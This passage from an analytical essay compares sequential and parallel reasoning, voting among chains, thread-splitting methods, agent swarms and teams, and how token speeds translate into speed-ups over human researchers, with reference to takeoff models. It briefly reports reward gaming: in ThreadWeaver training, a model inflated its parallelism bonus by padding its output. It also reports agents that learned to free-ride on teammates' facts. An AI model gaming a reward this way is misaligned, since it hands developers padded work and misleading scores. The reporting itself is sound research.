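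The second part holds because a transformer that writes a fixed number of tokens is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth. Counting votes also takes only a fixed depth, so the chains and the vote form one circuit, and adding chains makes it wider but not deeper. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. If voting worked, TC⁰ would contain every problem in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, which is another conjecture.

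Real chains aren't limited to a fixed length, so the researchers also study a simplified model in which a chain explores the network by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. If each piece of the network is a single path of 1,000 links, a chain with 999 lookups always gives the right answer, but one with 499 or fewer is right exactly half the time, so voting among such short chains is no better than guessing. In a second kind of network, with a short and a long route at every junction, shortening the chains by a little over a quarter makes the number needed grow exponentially with the number of junctions. The researchers acknowledge that this model of how transformers explore a network lacks direct theoretical support.

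One experiment tested the idea by training small transformers to find paths through networks with junctions and dead ends. A model trained to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, solved the task perfectly. A model trained to write only the shortest path couldn't tell which way to go at a junction and did no better than random turns, which succeed with probability 1 / (3 × 4^(d − 1)) in a network of depth d. At that rate, a 50% chance of finding the path requires 33 chains at depth 3, 532 at depth 5 and about 545,000 at depth 10.

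Three larger open models, each with 32 billion parameters, needed chains of roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, and voting helped little below that length. Once chains were long enough, adding more of them improved results more efficiently than lengthening them. This suggests that a problem has a minimum chain length that must be reached before sampling many chains can work well.

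The theorem applies only to chains that don't communicate. Workers that do communicate can solve the connectivity task in few rounds, so the task isn't inherently serial in the sense of Liu and colleagues. Suppose each point has a worker with a list of the points reachable from it, and in each round every worker adds the lists of the points on its list. The distance covered doubles each round, so a path of 1,000 links takes ten rounds.

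### Experiments at equal compute

Most experiments give one long chain and many short ones the same total number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the parallel version, the attempts were independent and the final answer was chosen by majority vote. In the sequential version, the model could see its earlier attempts and try to improve on them. The tests were two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), each with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

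The sequential version did better in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and number of attempts. It tied in one and lost by half a percentage point in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with six attempts.

| Model | AIME 2025, sequential | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA-Diamond, sequential | GPQA-Diamond, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
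| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of the difference in mathematics. A model that reaches the limit partway through a problem can continue in the sequential version, but in the parallel version every attempt stops there. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, by Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), tested what appears to be the same Qwen3-235B model with somewhat longer chains. Voting among eight of those chains scored 83 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 40 percent for voting among nine in Sharma and Chopra's test. Sharma and Chopra's result therefore mostly confirms that chains have to be long enough to finish the problem, and is weaker evidence on whether extending them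 further helps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies a conceptually simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, then a series of those words, and has to keep a running total of their numbers. Without a chain of thought, even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers in one turn. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 added more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432.

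To test whether many short answers could match one long chain of thought, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answer many times without reasoning and took a vote at each turn. The answers used as many tokens in total as a written chain would. Voting helped only slightly, and the results remained far below those with a chain of thought. They note that a circuit of fixed depth can add a list of numbers, so a transformer could in principle learn to do this task without writing anything down. To rule this out, they repeated the main test with multiplication of two-by-two matrices, which experts believe no fixed-depth circuit can do for long lists. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

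Sinha and colleagues add that other researchers have found sampling highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, which fits the sampling formula. A running total is wrong if any step is wrong, and a chain that skips the steps has almost no chance of being right by luck. A fresh start helps more on many mathematics problems, because they have several routes to the answer and one good idea can make the rest easy.

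Experiments from autumn 2026 were less favourable to long chains. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) compared 60 independent answers with methods that revise earlier answers over many rounds, on olympiad mathematics and reasoning games. Within four rounds, 53.8 percent of the sequential runs settled on a set of similar answers that they rarely left. When only one model was used, revision didn't consistently solve more problems than independent tries, even when a right answer in any round counted as a solution.

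Rance and colleagues then had a randomly chosen model write each new answer, reasoning that different models get stuck in different places. The share of runs that got stuck early fell by 21 percentage points, and the share of problems for which the sequential methods found a right answer was 3.3 percentage points higher than for independent tries. But mixing models also made the system more likely to abandon right answers. Final accuracy improved only when the researchers changed the mixture during the run, and the gain was about two percentage points. Current models seem to run out of new ideas when they reread their own work, which may also be why agents in the two-week coding contest stopped improving within a day. Rance and colleagues didn't test frontier models, which may do better.

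Yang and colleagues likewise found little benefit from revision. One of their models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems in a single try, 48 when it criticised and revised its answer, and 52 when it wrote three answers and chose one. Revision used only about half the budget of writing three answers. On 160 office tasks in simulated apps, having the model review its own progress every two steps cut its successes from 78 to 55. Sampling didn't help much there either. Because an agent can't take back an email it has sent, the model drafted several plans and carried out one, instead of making several full attempts. It completed 81 tasks with four times the budget.

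Reliable feedback makes a second attempt more valuable. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a very small model on AIME 2025. In the sequential version, if a checker found that the first attempt had failed, the model was told so and could try once more with that attempt in view. Independent tries did slightly better with only a few attempts, but with large budgets the sequential version matched the success rate of 2,048 independent tries using about 1.7 times fewer attempts.

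### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In some experiments, longer reasoning was associated with worse answers. Agarwal and colleagues generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and compared short and long chains on the same problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Easy problems, short chains | Easy problems, long chains | Hard problems, short chains | Hard problems, long chains |
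|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |

All eight models did better with short chains on easy problems, but three did better with long chains on hard problems, by 1 to 23 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how their developers trained them. These figures show that a long chain is often a sign that the model is struggling, at least on problems it can also solve quickly. They don't show that writing more causes mistakes, since a model that can't find the answer will keep writing for longer.

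Forcing a model to continue gives more direct evidence. In *It's Not That Simple*, Wu (2025) added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish, to keep it thinking. In repeated runs of four models on AIME 2024, the answer stayed the same after the first "Wait" in 70 to 99 percent of cases. When answers changed, they sometimes switched from wrong to right and back. In one example, a model decides that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, then corrects itself, and after another "Wait" returns to its mistake.

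Cutting chains short consistently hurt performance, because the models had to answer before they had finished reasoning. Wu contrasts both methods with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes how long to think. Models trained this way write longer chains as they improve, and they exceed their earlier best results. So whether a week of thinking is worth the wait depends on whether developers have trained the model to use that time, because a model without such training will mostly repeat itself.

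### Comparisons at equal clock time

Experiments at equal compute show which method uses compute more efficiently, but the speed of research depends more on which method finishes first, and that can be a different one. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compares a single run of up to 1.6 million tokens on a proof with, for example, eight independent runs of 200,000 tokens each. Both use the same total, but at 50 tokens a second the single run takes up to nine hours, while the eight runs take 67 minutes in parallel. Similarly, Sharma and Chopra's sequential method with six attempts can take six times as long as the parallel method it outperforms.

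If clock time is the only constraint, running extra chains alongside the first can only help, as long as something can pick out the right answer. The time saved depends on how much shorter the chains can be when there are more of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, using s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 500 high-school competition problems. A single chain reached 83.3 percent accuracy with about 2,500 tokens. Voting among shorter chains took nine times as many tokens in total but reached the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because the chip reads the model's weights once for all the chains.

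Going from one chain to 16 improved accuracy by nearly 10 percent and took almost no extra time. By 64 chains, accuracy was improving only slightly, and the chains had begun to slow one another down because of their caches.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) goes further and has reasoning models skip their thinking. Choosing the best of many such answers gave better results than one full chain of thought, at much lower latency. But *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without reasoning to one attempt with it, and found that the better method varied even among three similar tests of short programming tasks. On the first test, accuracy was almost equal, and the eight attempts took less than half the time. On the second, the single reasoning attempt was slightly more accurate and 1.64 times faster. On the third, the eight attempts were slightly more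 accurate and took about as long as the single one.

An operator who samples many chains can also save time by not waiting for the slowest. A vote among all the chains takes as long as the longest one, as *ThreadWeaver* (2025) points out, but the operator can stop as soon as the first few finish. When Agarwal and colleagues did this with eight chains of DeepSeek-R1, the wait fell from 14,600 tokens to 6,400. Accuracy rose slightly on AIME 2024 and fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on the two halves of AIME 2025. With Qwen3-32B, the wait fell from 19,300 tokens to 3,500, but accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 90 percent to 40 percent. With a checker, the operator would avoid this loss by ignoring quick wrong answers and stopping at the first right one.

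Wang and colleagues' result gives a rough estimate of λ, an exponent used in takeoff models. Nine times as many tokens made the work 1.6 times faster, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.5, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. For a search in which each short try has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, λ would be close to 1, because a thousand chains would finish several hundred times sooner than one chain making the tries in turn. For Rule 110, λ would be close to zero. A single measurement on school mathematics doesn't show where research falls in this range. Also, λ in the takeoff models describes researchers who can build on one another's results, which independent chains can't do.

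## Dividing one problem among threads and agents

Chains can cooperate instead of each attempting the whole problem independently. They can take different parts of the work, with one agent proving a lemma while another checks special cases, or they can test rival approaches. The reasoning then continues from their combined results. For its Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that asked for a proof and other groups versions that asked for a disproof. Much of this work was likely to fail, but trying the versions one after another would have taken longer.

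### Total work and the critical path

The time that cooperation can save depends on the total work, which is the number of tokens that all the agents write, and on the critical path, which is the longest sequence of dependent steps. Suppose a project takes a million tokens in total and its critical path is 200,000 tokens long. At 50 tokens a second, one agent needs about five and a half hours. With any number of agents, the project still takes at least 67 minutes, because the tokens on the critical path have to be written in order. Cooperation can therefore make the project at most five times as fast.

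Ten agents can get fairly close to this limit if coordination costs nothing and no agent sits idle while a step is ready for it. All ten can be busy at once for at most the time it takes to write 100,000 tokens, because by then they have done all the work. Whenever an agent is idle, the others are already working on every step that is ready, including the next one on the critical path. That can last for at most the time it takes to write 200,000 tokens. The project therefore takes no longer than 300,000 tokens written in a row, or 100 minutes, which is at least 3.3 times faster than one agent. (A more careful count gives 3.6, the same as Amdahl's law with f = 0.8 and s = 10.)

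By the careful count, the guaranteed speed-up is 4.8 with a hundred agents and 5.0 with a thousand. The parallel-labour exponent λ is about 0.55 when going from one agent to ten, which is close to what takeoff models assume, but only 0.13 when going from ten to a hundred. A constant λ can therefore be about right for small teams and much too optimistic for large ones.

### Threads within one chain of thought

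*ThreadWeaver* describes a way to train a model to divide up its own reasoning. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The trained model works like this:

1. It reasons in the ordinary way until it reaches several pieces of work that don't depend on each other, and writes a short numbered outline of them.
2. The software starts a separate thread for each item. All the threads begin with the same text and run at the same time, but they can't see one another.
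3. When every thread has finished, the software joins their full texts together, and the model continues from there. It can branch again later.

The researchers began with solutions that Qwen3-8B had written as single chains. GPT-5 marked the parts that could run in parallel and edited them lightly so that they no longer referred to one another. After training on the resulting 959 examples, the model wrote parallel solutions to about 53,000 problems. The researchers then trained it again on the 17,491 solutions that had the right format and the right answer.

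The last stage was reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 point plus a bonus for parallelism:

bonus = 0.5 × (1 − critical path / total tokens), up to a maximum of 0.2

A correct solution that uses 20,000 tokens in total, with 15,000 tokens on the critical path, earns a bonus of 0.125. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so the model gains nothing by shortening the critical path if that makes its answer wrong.

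This bonus depends on the share of the text that is off the critical path, so a model can also increase it by writing more text off that path. Something like this happened in one version of the training, which used a common method of rescaling rewards. When all the attempts at a problem were correct, the rescaling exaggerated small differences in the bonus. On AIME 2024, total text grew from 21,100 tokens to 30,100, while accuracy fell from 79.9 percent to 74.8. A larger share of the text was off the critical path, but the path itself grew from 16,900 tokens to 18,700.

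The researchers compared the final model with a version of Qwen3-8B that received the same reinforcement learning but reasoned in a single chain. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests was almost the same, at 71.9 percent for ThreadWeaver and 72.2 percent for the single chain. The average critical path fell by a factor of 1.14, from 15,100 tokens to 13,200. Clock time fell by the same factor, from 162 seconds to 142, in a trial on 50 problems that used four chips instead of one.

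Across the six tests, the average speed-up ranged from 1.03 times on AIME 2025 to 1.53 times on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations. The largest speed-up on any problem was 3.56 times. AIME 2025 had the longest chains, so the test with the most time to save gained the least, though this is only one test and one small model.

### Splitting a task or trying alternatives

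*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems like ThreadWeaver miss most of the parallelism in hard reasoning because they focus on splitting a problem into subtasks, all of which the final answer needs. For example, a geometry problem may require two distances, and two threads can calculate one each. But models also spend a lot of time on trials, which are alternative attempts that may fail. Asked to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, a model might try 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which gives 21, before it finds 9 × 10 / 6 + 9. It could instead test both expressions at once.

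Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning steps of nine models. Trials made up 51 to 76 percent of the steps that could run in parallel on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 37 to 69 percent on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers had only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning.

These shares overstate how much time parallel trials can save. A model that tries ideas one at a time can stop when one works, so running ten attempts at once saves no time if the first would have succeeded. The model can also learn from each failure before choosing the next idea.

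The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on ThreadWeaver's examples, to which they added labels for the two kinds of branch and extra trial branches. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the use of each kind of branch and, in some versions, penalized a long critical path. The most accurate version scored 84.7 percent on four mathematics tests, compared with 81.0 for ThreadWeaver, with a similar critical path. Reinforcement learning helped most when the critical path was tightly limited. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the best version solved 34.7 percent of AIME 2024, compared with 16.8 percent for a version trained without reinforcement learning. With a limit of 24,576 tokens, the scores were 75.7 and 70.2 percent.

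Zhang and colleagues report an average acceleration of about 1.7 times, which is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the critical path. This compares Parason with the same model writing all its branches one after another, but a model that reasons in a single chain wouldn't write all of them. On AIME 2024, their figures imply an average critical path of about 19,000 tokens and a total of 32,800. The single-chain model in the ThreadWeaver experiments solved the same test with 19,400 tokens. The training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Parason wrote 70 percent more text and finished hardly any sooner. Zhang and colleagues also measured clock times 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than sequential execution, but that comparison may have the same weakness.

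### Teams of agents

A thread is a short stretch of reasoning, whereas an agent in a team can work for hours with its own tools. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator agent splits up a task, creates subagents to work on the parts and combines their results.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents unchanged, because training them all together would make it hard to tell which agent was responsible for a result. The training has to prevent both "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself, and "spurious parallelism", in which it creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot therefore gives the orchestrator one bonus for creating subagents and another when they complete their work. It reduces both bonuses to zero during training,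 so that by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the quality of the result.

Moonshot measures time in critical steps. A task consists of a series of stages, and each stage counts as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 5, 8 and 20 steps. The stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 34 in total. Splitting the 20-step job in half would reduce the count to 11, but splitting either of the others wouldn't reduce it. Because Moonshot limits critical steps during training, an orchestrator gains little from extra subagents unless they shorten the longest branch.

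On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0 percent and a single agent scored 72.7 percent. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the speedup was largest at the highest score. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information, the swarm scored 78.4 percent and a single agent scored 60.6 percent. But a single agent with software to manage its context scored 74.9 percent, so most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping each agent's context short, which doesn't require multiple agents.

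*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce its training. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page now lists up to 300 subagents but the same time saving of 3 to 4.5 times. Running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more at once than any other orchestrator, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer.

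The table shows quality, time and token use. The baseline for ThreadWeaver and Parason is the single-chain model from the ThreadWeaver experiments, and their speed-ups are calculated from the length of the critical path in tokens.

| System and test | Score of a single chain or agent | Score with divided work | Speed-up | Total tokens compared with a single chain or agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadWeaver, AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 1.14 | 1.1 times |
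| Parason, AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 74 to 78 | about 1.0 | 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm, WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 3 to 4.5 | Not reported |

The swarm probably does so much better because a hundred facts can be looked up separately, while the steps of a competition problem mostly depend on one another.

### When more agents help and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and software combined their outputs. In the others, the agents had an orchestrator, debated with one another, or did both. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025, and gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and its relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

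| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3 percent), although they used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents. Kim and colleagues also cite Anthropic, which built a multi-agent research system and reported that agents consume 15 times more tokens.

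The logs show why the results varied so much. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

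Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. But they measured quality at a fixed total budget, which puts teams at a disadvantage because each member gets only part of it. A company that cares more about time than money could give every member a full budget.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of copies of one model. With two older open models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once the team grew past its best size, while accuracy on knowledge tasks was less sensitive to team size. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse in teams than alone.

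Results from actual research are more encouraging. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) used agents to search for ways to enlarge the energy gap of an exotic electronic state. Swarms that shared findings outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. They explored more widely, combined ideas and built on each other's results. Larger swarms did better on only one of the study's two physical models. The best result on that model rose from 7.1 with five agents to 10.8 with 48, while on the other it was about 16 with either number.

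### What limits the gain

Some coordination steps lengthen the critical path. Agents can't start on their parts until one of them has decided how to divide the work, and the result isn't ready until the parts have been combined. If these steps add 50,000 tokens to the critical path in the million-token example, the maximum speed-up falls from five to four. Dividing the work well may be especially hard in research, where the parts often become clear only after someone has made progress.

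Checking and combining results can take longer than producing them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set swarms of coding agents to work on optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had written many notes, draft papers and formal proofs. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they had checked so far, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Software can check formal proofs much faster, but most research isn't written as formal proofs.

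Sharing information also gets harder as a team grows. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) considers a task in which each of N agents holds one fact and at least one agent has to collect them all. If each transfer succeeds with probability q, a given agent gets every fact with probability q^(N − 1). At q = 0.95, that probability is 86 percent for four agents, 46 percent for 16 and 4 percent for 64. If every agent sends its fact to all the others, four agents process 12 deliveries and 16 process 240.

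Jha and colleagues trained very small models on this task in teams of four, and 93 percent of the teams succeeded. The same agents did fairly well in teams of up to 12 but struggled in teams of 16. Training had to reward the whole team. When training rewarded each agent only for its own answer, many learned to wait for the others' facts without sending their own, and success fell to 13 percent.

Large teams can avoid much of this overhead by communicating rarely. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of 2.7 million messages for the Navier–Stokes proof. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens written. With 10,000 agents, each sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. The agents evidently did most of their thinking alone, although a single message may have gone to many readers.

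Agents also duplicate each other's work, and copies of one model are especially prone to this because they have the same habits. In another of Jha and colleagues' experiments, four agents each searched their own copy of a maze for the exit. Every junction listed its doors in the same order. Agents that couldn't communicate tended to choose the first door, so they succeeded much less often when the exit was behind the third. Agents that could send messages claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was.

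Communication cut repeated exploration nearly in half. Four communicating agents did almost as well as six independent ones, and six communicating agents did almost as well as eight independent ones. Communication helped less in the largest teams, because with enough independent agents, one nearly always found the exit anyway.

Copies of a model can also make the same mistakes, so one copy may approve another's error. Giving each copy different instructions can help. Using different models can also help, although the gain was small in Rance and colleagues' experiments.

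### Why copies may cooperate better than people

Much of what people know about large teams comes from human organisations, where new members need weeks to learn what the others know. AI agents can share information much more easily. In ThreadWeaver, each new thread starts with everything the model has written so far, and the serving software can reuse the cache instead of processing the text again. When the threads finish, the main chain gets their full text. A person needs about half an hour to read a report of 10,000 tokens, but a model can read it in seconds. Agents can also read each other's code and logs directly, and they don't compete for credit unless training gives them a reason to.

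Kim and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that a single agent has its whole history available, whereas a team loses information when it compresses what it knows into messages. Teams can avoid this loss by sharing everything, but that soon takes a lot of memory. A hundred reports of 10,000 tokens each add up to a million tokens, which every agent that reads them has to keep in its cache. Moonshot's subagents therefore send back only the results that matter for the task. Sharing everything may also lead the agents to pursue the same ideas, when much of a team's value lies in trying different ones.

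If AI agents cooperate better than people, λ should be higher for them than in estimates from human research, but easier sharing doesn't shorten the critical path.

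## Converting token speed into speed relative to a human

To get a speed multiplier from the speed and length of a chain, a forecaster also has to know how long a person would take over the same task, and how long the AI has to wait for its tools, for example while a program runs:

multiplier = human time / (serial tokens × time per token + time waiting for tools)

Serial tokens are the ones on the critical path, so text that other agents write in the meantime doesn't count.

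Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and takes a model 400,000 serial tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model writes for 67 minutes, which makes it 7.2 times faster than the person. If it also waits an hour for tests to run, it needs just over two hours and is only 3.8 times faster. Chips that generate 1,000 tokens a second would cut the writing to under seven minutes, but the tests would still take an hour, so the model would be 7.2 times faster than the person. Even a model that wrote instantly would be only eight times faster.

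The human time is also uncertain, because it depends on the person. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how the code and the contest worked, and about 10 minutes on the latest record, though the contributor called the 10 minutes unrepresentative. An AI that needed an hour for each record would be about 70 times faster than this person on the first and about six times slower on the latest.

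### How fast people think

Dean compares rates directly, without reference to a task, using an implied baseline of 10 words of human thought a second, or 600 a minute. That is four times as fast as ordinary English speech, at about 150 words a minute, and two and a half times as fast as adults read silently, at about 240.

Thought could well be faster than speech or reading, since the mouth limits speech and a reader has to take in somebody else's sentences. People also abbreviate when they talk to themselves. In 1990 R. J. Korba estimated the rate of inner speech from people who solved problems silently and then spelled out what they had been thinking. Their inner speech was equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute when written out in full. That figure depends heavily on how much the participants added when they spelled out their thoughts.

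The table applies each baseline to a model that writes 230 tokens a second, the speed Dean forecasts for AI researchers in early 2027. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 170 words a second.

| Human baseline | Words a second | Speed of the model relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2.5 | 69 times |
| Silent reading | 4 | 43 times |
| Dean's baseline | 10 | 17 times |
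| Korba's estimate of inner speech | 67 | 2.6 times |

Ten words a second is a reasonable value within this range, but the range is so wide that the comparison is nearly useless. People also do much of their thinking without words. An engineer may picture how a part fits or recognise a kind of bug at a glance, and we can't sensibly convert either into a number of words.

Dean's baseline of ten words a second is about 13 tokens a second, or 48,000 an hour. Comparing a model's token rate with this baseline therefore gives the right multiplier, leaving tools aside, if the model needs about 48,000 serial tokens for each hour of human work, which researchers can measure. The eight-hour task above needs 50,000 per hour, close to what Dean's figures assume.

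### Tokens per hour of human work

The next table shows how the multiplier depends on how many serial tokens a model needs per hour of human work, again excluding time for tools. The top and bottom rows correspond to a problem that takes a mathematician 100 hours and a model 1 million or 20 million tokens, respectively.

| Serial tokens per hour of human work | Multiplier at 50 tokens a second | At 100 | At 750 |
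|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 36 | 270 |
| 50,000 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 54 |
| 200,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 13.5 |

A model can need few tokens for a task that takes a person hours, if those hours go into things other than reasoning. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs over three hours to type a 7,500-word report. A model generating 100 tokens a second writes the same report, about 10,000 tokens, in 100 seconds. Models also remember much that people have to look up, and they read new material in parallel. A task that is mostly reading documentation and writing routine code can therefore have a very high multiplier.

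Other work takes a model more steps than a person. A mathematician with years of experience on one kind of problem may see at once which approaches are hopeless, while a model may have to write out several before rejecting them. A person remembers yesterday's work on a project, but an agent that has discarded its earlier text has to work from a summary and sometimes rediscover what the summary left out. Operators also often make one copy wait while another reviews its work, which adds the review to the critical path.

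The ratio probably varies more between tasks than serving speeds vary between providers. It also changes as models improve. The ratio for hard research matters most for a forecast, but it is the hardest to measure because few people record how many hours a discovery took.

### Working all week

The multiplier so far compares speed per hour of work. An agent can also work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person with an ordinary 40-hour job. An agent that finishes eight-hour tasks in 67 minutes is 7.2 times faster than a person on each one. In a week it can do about 150 of them, 30 times as many as the five a person can do.

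Forecasters should state whether a figure includes this gain. If "30 times human speed" already refers to work done per calendar week, multiplying it by 4.2 counts the gain twice and inflates the figure to 126.

Working through the night matters most for long tasks. The mathematician needs two and a half weeks to work 100 hours. A model that writes 20 million tokens at 50 a second needs slightly more hours but finishes in under five days.

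The full factor of 4.2 applies only if the agent can keep working without human input. If it needs a decision at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it loses 63 hours. Human researchers also get some use out of nights and weekends by leaving experiments running. Many of them work more than 40 hours a week, and compared with a 60-hour week, the factor drops to 2.8.

### Agents on tasks with known human times

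METR's best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon, measures task difficulty, not running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in one hour. Agents' running times vary by model, task and set-up, but agents are typically several times faster than people. METR (2026), a separate note on the measure's limits, also describes AIs as usually much faster than humans when they solve a task.

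The condition that they solve it matters a great deal. Suppose an agent tries an eight-hour task for 67 minutes and fails half the time, and that a person then does the task from scratch. On average, the work takes 67 minutes plus half of eight hours, or a little over five hours. The agent is 7.2 times faster when it succeeds, but using it makes the work only 1.6 times faster. An instant agent with the same success rate would make it twice as fast. With a success rate of 90 percent, the 67-minute agent would make the work 4.2 times faster, so reliability can be worth more than token speed. (This assumes that somebody notices the failure immediately.)

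Agents also tend to lose their advantage as tasks get longer. METR says current agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Its test of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun shows how far the multiplier can fall. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each and up to five days to beat a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training time. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could run experiments in parallel.

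When METR tested the results again, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were only random noise. Based on interviews and a language model's estimates, METR puts the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent, so Opus 4.8's gain was worth about 24 hours of human work. If the agent took the full five days, or 120 hours, it worked at about a fifth of human speed. A person working eight-hour days would also have finished sooner, in three working days.

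This probably makes the agents look too slow. METR reports that their progress usually flattened out, and its software pushed them to keep going, so they may have found most of their improvements early. The human estimate is probably too low as well, because it leaves out background thinking, which one contributor put at 500 hours over a year. However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

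GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, or at least one every 11 minutes, but most were small changes to the same few settings. Someone who timed only how quickly the agents wrote and tested code would have concluded that they were far faster than people.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR doesn't give their share of clock time, but earlier agents, which had a single machine and couldn't run experiments in parallel, spent money on generating tokens only about half as fast as later ones. If each agent was writing a single chain, the earlier ones must have been waiting for at least half the time.

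METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) studies people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also counts only active human time, which leaves out time when the model worked while the person was idle.

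### Porting Bun in 11 days

Some of the most impressive times come from projects that used many agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of code in another language into Rust. The translation passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

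Taken at face value, the agents finished 33 times sooner. But they wrote 690 million output tokens, which would take one chain 160 days at 50 tokens a second. The speed-up then breaks down roughly as follows:

- One agent writing without a pause would have needed 1.6 times fewer hours than one engineer.
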